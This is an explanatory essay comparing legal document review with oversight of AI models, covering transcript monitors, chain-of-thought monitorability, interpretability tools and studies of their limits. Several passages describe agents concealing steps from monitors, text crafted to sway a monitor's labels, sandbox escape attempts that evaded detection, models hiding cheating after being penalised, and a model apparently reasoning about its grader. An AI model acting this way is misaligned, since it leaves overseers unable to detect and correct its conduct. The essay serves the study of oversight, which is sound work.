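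Courts have begun to extend this approach to generative AI. In January, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) reported that no ruling had yet approved using generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. In June, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let LinkedIn use it for that purpose in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. The tool would make the final decision on 204,444 documents, and people would check samples of its decisions. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) takes the ruling as a sign that courts will treat generative AI as another form of technology-assisted review. The precedent is limited because the plaintiffs had not objected to the tool itself and the order does not bind other courts. In December 2025, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal took a more cautious position, accepting such tools as a supplement to human review.

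The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for LinkedIn's error rates and elusion estimates. Beeler refused because they had not identified a specific gap in the documents they received. But only LinkedIn had the documents needed to calculate elusion, so an opponent may struggle to show that something is missing. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *Cerebras*, where the parties had agreed in advance on checks that included logs of the prompts they gave the AI. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* reports that the court in an earlier case, *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2025), wanted the parties' protocol to cover validation.

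LinkedIn also filtered its files with 25 keyword searches before the AI read anything. Beeler allowed this because the full files of 19 employees would have totaled several terabytes. However, sampling the AI's decisions can't show which documents the keywords excluded, which was the problem in 1985. If the keywords capture 60% of the responsive documents and the AI finds 88% of those, overall recall is 53%. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) therefore includes a separate check on documents that search terms exclude.

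### Generative models as reviewers

A generative tool needs no labelled examples. Lawyers describe in ordinary language what counts as responsive, and the model classifies each document and gives reasons and supporting passages. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave tested one such tool on 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the tool found 88% of the responsive documents, while a team of 24 people using older ranking software found 64%. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98% reduction in lawyers' review time, though Relativity sells the tool.

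Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the two methods comparable. The main difference was whether people or the machine made the final decisions. The human team rejected 34% of the documents that Redgrave's expert considered responsive, so even a perfect ranking could not have raised the recall of that team's review above about 66%. If the same team had screened the generative tool's choices, the tool's recall would have fallen to 59.5%.

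Without human screening, the older software's recall was 97%, against 88% for the generative tool. This is weak evidence for the older software, because it had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman have better evidence from another older method, which roughly matched the generative tool after learning from only 2,000 of the team's decisions. But they developed that method themselves, and the expert's sample contained only 73 responsive documents, too few to distinguish between methods that perform similarly.

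All these figures measure agreement with one expert. Cormack and Grossman cite studies in which professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked as responsive. By the same measure, one expert who judged the same documents twice agreed with himself on only 60% to 81%. Machines have largely removed the limit on reading for this task, but people still disagree about which documents are responsive.

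### When the author of the record knows about the reviewer

Lawyers can trust a machine's reading partly because of the setting. A person can usually tell whether a document is relevant to a request by reading that document alone. The opposing side wants any missing documents and can ask a judge for help. The collection is fixed, so a sample can show roughly how many documents the machine missed. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) contrasts this with AI-generated text, where nothing in the text reveals a fact it leaves out and a reader can find the omission only by redoing the work.

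A company can also sample the AI transcripts that its monitor has passed as harmless. Most documents in a lawsuit were written for other purposes, by people who did not know how anyone would later search them, but an agent that expects a monitor may leave out a step or describe it in innocent terms. The person who samples the transcripts will then read the same misleading account that the monitor read. If concealment led the samplers in the earlier example to recognise only five of the 15 responsive documents in front of them, the review would look better, because they would estimate that 300 documents were missing instead of 900 and that recall was 93% instead of 82%.

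An agent might also write text that influences the monitor directly. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) describes a related weakness, and its full title demonstrates how to exploit it by including a search phrase and the statement that the paper is "perfectly relevant". An agent hiding misconduct would want its documents labelled irrelevant, but a similar method might work.

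People under investigation also shape their records, and no review can recover a shredded file. But an opponent in a lawsuit can look for copies elsewhere and question witnesses under oath. An AI company often builds the agent, runs the monitor and holds the transcripts, so no opponent is looking for what the monitor missed. Missing a transcript may also do much more harm than missing a document in a lawsuit. A party can often prove its case with one in five responsive documents missing, because several documents may prove the same point. But if only one transcript records a theft of data, a monitor with 80% recall has a one in five chance of missing it.

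A reviewer also needs to know how the machine chose what to show. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a federal judge considered an expert's opinions to be based partly on the prompts her team had used to select documents for her. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026) describes a US Justice Department memorandum from December 2026. The memorandum directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people told an AI system to do and what the system did, but it does not require companies to keep any particular records. If neither a company nor its AI provider stores the prompts and outputs, reviewers have no discarded material to sample.

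## Long chains of thought

People who oversee AI models rarely have the outside evidence available in a lawsuit, so they rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. On a hard task, this text can be tens of thousands of words long, and other AI models do most of the reading.

### Why written reasoning can serve as evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for this kind of monitoring. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, helped write it. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, without grading the reasoning that comes before them. Training therefore gives a model a direct reason to keep incriminating material out of the answers users see, but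 not out of its reasoning.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so a result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. The model must therefore write down part of any long enough calculation, much as a person multiplying two large numbers has to write down the intermediate results.

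Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model must write out some of its reasoning on a hard task, but not necessarily all of it. The harmful part may be short enough to leave out. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which later training could change. Still, models that misbehaved in tests often announced it with phrases such as "Let's hack", and Korbak and colleagues cite studies suggesting that monitors catch more when they read the reasoning as well as the actions.

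### From transcript to reviewer

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect worrying behaviour and trigger automatic safeguards or human review. Typically, the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Automatic safeguards may then block the agent's action or replace it with a safer one. People see only flagged transcripts, and often only some of those.

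Suppose agents produce a million transcripts, of which 100 contain misconduct. The monitor flags 80 of these, along with about 1,000 harmless transcripts, or one in every thousand. Reviewers who have time to read only 50 of the roughly 1,080 flagged transcripts, chosen at random, will find about four cases of misconduct. If they read all the flagged transcripts, they will find 80 cases, but not the 20 that the monitor missed. Lowering the monitor's threshold might catch some of those, but it would also produce more false alarms for people to read.

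The example assumes that reviewers recognise misconduct whenever they read it. Research on people who read models' reasoning gives some grounds for doubt.

### A test of human readers

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. The 30 reasoning texts came from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which each solved 15 grade-school maths problems.

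To find out what a sentence depended on, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model regenerate the later sentence with randomness switched off. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were from 0 to 10. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a change, ratings of 8 or more counted as no change, and the researchers excluded ratings in between. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

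Eighty people, all with a university degree and English as their first language, then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a model's reasoning up to a certain sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to choose which of the four would change the later sentence if removed, and as a hint they saw how the changed version began. They answered 29% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than on Qwen3's (21%). A scientific background, further education or experience with AI made no detectable difference.

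Agreement between participants was little help. On 25 questions at least half of them chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%.)

Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, and those who took longer on one were no more likely to get it right. The texts were also short and the maths easy. Their mistakes therefore look much more like failures of comprehension than a shortage of reading capacity, since more time should have eased a shortage. The evidence on time is not conclusive, because participants chose how long to spend and may have spent longest on the hardest questions. An experiment that gave some participants more time or training would be a better test.

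One of the researchers' examples shows why the task is so difficult. A boy runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. Its reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gives the same distance changes nothing, probably because the original problem also gives it, although a reader might well think the later sentence depends on the earlier one. But removing the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" makes the model start its solution in a different way.

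The experiment measured what made the model write a particular sentence next, which is narrower than what determined its answer. A reader could therefore understand that the answer depends on the 60 metres and still get the experiment's question wrong. Levy and colleagues give good evidence that people can't reconstruct a model's computation by reading its reasoning as if a person had written it. Their results are less informative about whether people can spot an openly stated plan to cheat, because that doesn't require reconstructing the computation.

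### Monitors that misunderstand

Language models can also misjudge reasoning even when they have all the information they need. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three other models judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

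For one of the three models it judged, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched it 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It approved one claim that certain characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. This could not happen because the functions involved all stop at the first such character. When the researchers required the jury to quote evidence for each condition, it accepted almost nothing.

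A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the task was possible. The jury consisted of GPT-5.4 and two less capable OpenAI models, and current models would probably do better. But more reading time or more text would not have addressed this jury's main weakness.

Sometimes a monitor fails because nobody has told it what to look for. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine models as privacy monitors for a service with many customers. An assistant answered a question about one customer's records, and the monitor had to decide whether the answer came from another customer's records. In the easiest version, the assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A program of about 20 lines caught every case, while the models averaged 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

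Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with and without it, average accuracy rose from 59% to 84%. These sessions were only two lines long, so the monitors had received the evidence. The monitors resemble the investors in *Lazy Prices*, who had both years' reports but apparently did not think to compare them.

### Does length hurt the monitor or help it?

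A longer chain of thought gives the monitor more to read, but it may also explain more. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) cites earlier studies in which wordy reasoning made weaker models worse at oversight and demanded more effort from human readers, but its own results mostly suggest the opposite.

They measured legibility, how easily a reader can follow a text, by whether a weaker model could make use of it. They gave small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning, then progressively more of it, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The main score is the average over all these points:

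legibility score = sum of the accuracy at each point ÷ number of points.

If a small model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the text, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the score is 55%. A text that skips important steps will score low, because the small model can't fill them in.

Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 models on maths, science and logic problems. Longer reasoning tended to score higher for legibility, with a correlation of 0.68. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for legibility, while the model with the longest reasoning, averaging about 5,700 tokens, ranked second. One plausible explanation is that a more capable model needs to write down fewer steps, which leaves gaps in the reasoning for less capable readers.

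In maths, small monitors that judged whether a piece of reasoning had reached the right answer also raised fewer false alarms about models with high legibility scores. In science, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts. Roytburg and colleagues tested only very small models as monitors, not human readers, for whom a few thousand extra tokens may be a greater burden.

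Xu's longer tests provide the clearest evidence that length can make a monitor less accurate. The leaked information looked plausible, so a monitor could not detect the leak from one session. Xu therefore ran each session again with the other customer's data changed, and gave seven monitors both versions and a rule for comparing them. As the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, two of the monitors fell from nearly perfect accuracy to barely better than chance, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed about as accurate or improved slightly.

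The two monitors' early scores showed no sign of this. A company that tested its monitor only on short sessions could therefore use it on long ones without knowing that it would fail. But these were artificial records of tool use, not chains of thought, and the seven monitors were considerably weaker than today's best models. Five of the seven coped with the longer records, which suggests that failing on them is a fault to test for in each monitor rather than a general barrier.

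Length can also make it harder for an agent to hide something. AISI instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to omit content, the results don't show how often models do so without instructions.

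The formula for random sampling also suggests why a model would find it harder to keep a long text free of slips. If a model has a 1% chance of letting something slip in every 1,000 words, and each slip is independent of the others, the chance of at least one slip is 2% in a text of 2,000 words and about 39% in one of 50,000. An overseer who reads all 50,000 words has that 39% chance of seeing a slip, but a person who has time for only 2,000 of them has a 2% chance. Long reasoning may thus make machine monitors more effective, since they can read all of it, while making unaided human reading almost useless.

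### What happens when reasoning gets shorter

Developers have a commercial reason to shorten reasoning, because generating each token takes time and money. Shorter reasoning would make oversight easier if length were the main obstacle. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train three small models to reason more briefly, and examined what a monitor could still detect.

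Researchers planted a cue that might sway the model's answer and checked whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could tell if it had. In one test, the cue was the user's opinion, and the monitor did almost as well when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. It may take only a sentence to acknowledge that a user's views influenced an answer.

In another test, a medical question came with a misleading remark, for example that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. The monitor was scored on both catching real influence and avoiding false alarms. Moderate shortening again did little damage, but under the tightest limit the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and for one of them it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the remark. In other cases the model mentioned it, but as support for a medical argument that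 seemed sufficient without it.

These losses depended more on how far training had compressed a model's reasoning relative to its usual length than on the number of words, which explained them poorly. One model's reasoning was longer than another's but much harder to monitor, scoring 0.49 against 0.83. A company therefore can't tell whether a model has become harder to monitor just by counting tokens.

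Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by asking whether the reasoning on one question helped other models predict the answer to a similar question. They calculated

gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If the reasoning raises prediction accuracy from 60% to 72%, it closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. This share fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases, mostly because the retrained models gave less consistent answers. One model's decisions about whether patients had diabetes originally depended almost entirely on glucose levels, which matched its reasoning. After training, the model still gave glucose as the main factor, in reasoning that was as easy to read as before, but the reasoning was a much worse guide to its answers because they no longer followed glucose reliably.

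### Reading once, checking many times

A monitor normally checks a transcript against particular rules, so if a company later adds a rule, perhaps after an incident, the monitor has to read every stored transcript again. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with reusable ledgers. One model reads each transcript once and writes a short factual account of what the agent did, including recipients, amounts and files. This model is not given the later rules and does not judge the agent. Another model then checks each new rule against the ledger alone.

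The total cost is

cost with a ledger = cost of writing it + number of rules × cost of checking it.

In the main set of tests, writing a ledger took about 32,000 tokens and each check of it about 2,000, while each check of the original transcript took about 30,000. The ledger uses slightly more tokens for a single rule, but for eight rules it uses about 49,000 instead of 240,000. Much of the saving disappears if the company knows all the rules in advance, because a model can then check them all in one reading.

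Ledgers could also save people time. At average reading speed, a person would need about an hour and a half to read a typical transcript from these tests, and less than four minutes to read a ledger of the intended length. The ledger meets Simon's condition for a useful filter because it takes in far more information than it passes on.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared the ledgers with full transcripts, using the same model to read both. Each figure below is the chance that a transcript that breaks a rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.50.

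| What the monitor had to check | Reading the ledger | Rereading the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that combine several facts | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Emails to anyone the user had not mentioned | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Customer-service rules in plain wording | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Sabotage by agents operating a computer | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The ledger did at least as well on all eight of the main sets of rules and significantly better on four. A short account that keeps each action together with its details seems easier to judge than a long transcript with the same facts scattered through it. Adding the full record of actions to the ledger often left the monitor's accuracy unchanged, and in two sets lowered it.

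The last row of the table shows the danger of omitting evidence, which in those tests lay in long files and command outputs that the ledgers had left out. Ledgers also did worse on rules about what a message said. One type of ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount that a spending rule depended on. Any fact missing from the ledger is missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original transcripts and having a person read them before any serious decision.

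Even the better results leave people with many alarms to check. With a threshold that allowed up to 10% false alarms, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations that combined several facts, while a larger model that reread the transcripts caught 45%. At a million transcripts, a 10% rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms. The researchers removed the agents' hidden reasoning before writing the ledgers, so a ledger makes it easier to check what an agent did but does not show why the agent did it. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledgers.

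### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Ledgers and better monitors can only work with what a model has written, and growing evidence suggests that models are becoming able to do more without writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

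AISI measured this with maths problems that models had to solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

Korbak and colleagues argued that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. This still holds for tasks beyond this level, and many agents' tasks take much longer than 40 minutes. But a harmful decision within such a task might need far less thought than the task itself. An agent could write thousands of words about how to repair a program without explaining why it had left a weakness in the code.

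If the reasoning is missing, a monitor has to rely on the agent's actions. AISI also tested this, by telling models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of the test runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Longer sequences of actions, like longer reasoning, appear to give a monitor more chances to notice something.

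Ordinary progress can make models' written reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results, and training on text from other models can also increase models' control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described weak control as reassuring. By November, OpenAI expected monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent, though it described both of its measures as imperfect substitutes for monitorability.

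Future designs could let models reason at length internally, without words. Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting such a design. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed independently verified reports on how much sequential reasoning companies' models can do unseen.

In the earlier example, the monitor caught 80 of 100 cases of misconduct. If half of the 100 cases left no sign in the transcript, the same monitor would catch about 40, so reviewers who read every flagged transcript could find no more than that. In an extreme case from Xu's tests, the leaked information looked plausible and monitors were given only one session. All of them performed at chance, whether the session had 2 turns or 64. Running the session a second time supplied the missing evidence, which rereading could not have done.

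Written reasoning still reveals a lot for now. Jordan Taylor, lead author of *Loss of Oversight*, called current oversight "pretty decent" in a personal comment. Taylor thinks people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad, for instance by reading their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

People can read only a tiny share of what models write, and more human reading would uncover more of the misconduct that monitors flag. Machine monitors can already read almost everything, so their results depend more on whether they understand the text and whether it contains the evidence. Missing evidence is the more worrying problem, because better monitors should understand more of the text, while progress in the models being monitored makes the evidence more likely to be missing.

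### Why developers can't simply train for clearer reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues suggest exploring ways to reward models for writing reasoning that others can follow, since current training rewards correct answers and largely ignores whether a weaker reader could use the text. Such rewards could make the reasoning less valuable as evidence, because its value comes partly from developers not having trained it to make a good impression.

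Penalising bad reasoning carries an even clearer risk. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it was cheating. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have reported an improvement. Developers can also put pressure on reasoning indirectly. If they train a model's final answers to look good, the same habits may spread to its reasoning, because the same network produces both.

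Some training of this kind may still be worthwhile. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that supervising a model's reasoning step by step might make the model safer even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues likewise accept that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability.

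Developers would need to measure both effects, so a readability score would not be enough. One way is to plant cues, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did, because the tester then knows what influenced the answer and can check whether the reasoning mentions it. If the text became easier to read after training but mentioned fewer of the cues that had changed the model's answers, it would be worse evidence of what influenced those answers.

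## Circuit diagrams from interpretability research

When a model's written reasoning leaves something out, its developer can look inside the model. The developer has every number in the network and can record every calculation behind each word. But a large model has billions of these numbers, and printing them out would explain nothing. Interpretability researchers try to turn them into an account that is short enough to read and close enough to the real computation to trust.

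### From neurons to an attribution graph

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives and passes on a number, its activation. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so knowing that one is active reveals little. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

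In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate a model's neurons using a much larger set of units, called features. The training penalised activity, so only a few features are active at any moment. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. A researcher can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One feature may respond to mentions of Texas, and another may make the model more likely to write "Austin".

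Replacing the neurons with features gives a replacement model, which is easier to study but only approximates the original. In a test on a smaller model, both models gave the same most likely next token half the time. To analyse a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as unexplained "errors". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model takes information from. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

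The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced one another and the output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Each connection has a strength:

influence = activation of the source × weight of its connection to the target.

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from "Texas" (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 1.2 from "say a capital" and 0.8 from an error term, for a total of 4.0. Half of the input then comes from "Texas", and a fifth comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

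### One question, from raw graph to diagram

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or worked out the state and then the capital.

The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, so at 235 active features per token, its raw graph would have roughly 2,350 features and more than a million possible connections. To prune the graph, software estimates how much each node affects the output through all the paths that lead there, then removes the least influential. Ameisen and colleagues report that their usual settings remove about 90% of nodes and 99.8% of connections, while explaining about 20% less of the model's behaviour. That would leave the Dallas graph with around 235 features. Pruned graphs still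 often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

People then manually label the remaining features and group those that play a similar role. For example, several features connected with Texas, including one for its law and government, become a single box. In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". A direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" suggests that the model also uses a memorised shortcut.

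Researchers could invent a neat story like this, so Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups, then tested the story on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

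### What a graph costs to read

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. But they gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, researchers spend four to eight hours per success.

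Each graph also explains only one token of output. The model with the longest reasoning in Roytburg and colleagues' tests wrote about 5,700 tokens per problem. At one hour per graph, explaining all the tokens for one problem would take about 5,700 hours, or nearly four years of six-hour working days. An overseer would therefore graph only some tokens, and would need another way to find the ones that matter.

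Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone generate graphs for popular open models. This increases the supply of graphs without increasing anyone's capacity to read them.

### What more reading could recover

Some of the information missing from a finished diagram was in the raw graph. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt asking for an acronym to four sizes. They scored each version for completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. Errors and removed nodes lower the score.

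| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader with more time could study 236 nodes instead of 27 and recover much of what pruning removed. Short diagrams may still be adequate for many purposes. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model's network, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most likely next words. However, that part may not explain an unlikely but dangerous output, which an overseer may care about more.

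Other information is missing from the graph, so more reading cannot recover it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose B because a feature had marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining. The researchers found their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

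Errors can hide just as much. When Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, the researchers could not trace why, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because people trying to evade a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one may be the explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally on when someone asks it a question. If a familiar name switches them off, the model may invent an answer, and the graph will omit the features whose inactivity caused the mistake. Finally, the replacement model may reach the same output as the original through a different computation. When the researchers altered features in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly diverged after that.

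Reading capacity is therefore only part of the problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and the method would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 16%:

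(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16.

### Software that labels and groups features

Labelling 30 million features at one minute each would take one person more than 300 years, so automation is an obvious way to reduce the human work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried automated grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

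Grouping is difficult partly because features are often narrower than the ideas people care about. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The right group also depends on the question. Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. They could be grouped to explain an acronym, where only the word's first letter mattered, but a question about technology might require keeping them separate.

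These results date from March 2025, and current models would probably write better labels. But people also mislabelled features when they relied on example passages. Addition allowed an unusually good check because the researchers could see how each feature behaved on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a feature they had labelled as sums ending in 5 was actually for adding the digits 6 and 9. An AI labeller with the same passages could easily make the same mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a label that performs well on one set of data may fail on another. Automated labelling will therefore help most if the software also tests its labels. Otherwise it may produce wrong labels faster, and groups of features based on those mistaken judgments would be less informative too.

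### Models with smaller circuits

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code while forcing most of their connection weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

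One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the text. Performance held up when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits at its average activity, but collapsed when they removed only the circuits.

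The researchers could also use a circuit to predict mistakes. In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. Its circuit estimated the nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers expected longer lists to dilute the signal and cause errors. Longer lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A reader who can predict a failure has understood more than one who can only give a plausible explanation of a past answer.

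Reading these circuits was still slow. The researchers spent roughly a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Each day's work produced a nearly complete account of how a small model handles every example of a trivial task. By comparison, an hour or two with an attribution graph gives a partial account of one answer from a much more capable model.

Follow-up work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in sparse models have an understandable role, but that this is not true of ordinary models. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe one reason ordinary models are hard to read directly. Features share limited space, so two features that are never active together can still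 have a strong connection that looks important but does nothing useful.

The main drawback of sparse models is the amount of compute they need. Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. The early results are promising, but the sparse model then becomes another replacement model, so an overseer would again have to check that it works the same way as the original.

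### Translating activity into text

A third approach skips the diagram and describes the model's activity in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. One turns the activity at a particular token into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to minimise:

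error = 1 − similarity between the original and the reconstructed activity.

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A description that omits most of the activity's content should make reconstruction harder. But this measure does not directly reward true descriptions, so the first model can add unsupported claims if they do not worsen the reconstruction.

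Developers already use the method to examine models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. Reviewers could not have found this in the model's written reasoning, because the model had not written it down.

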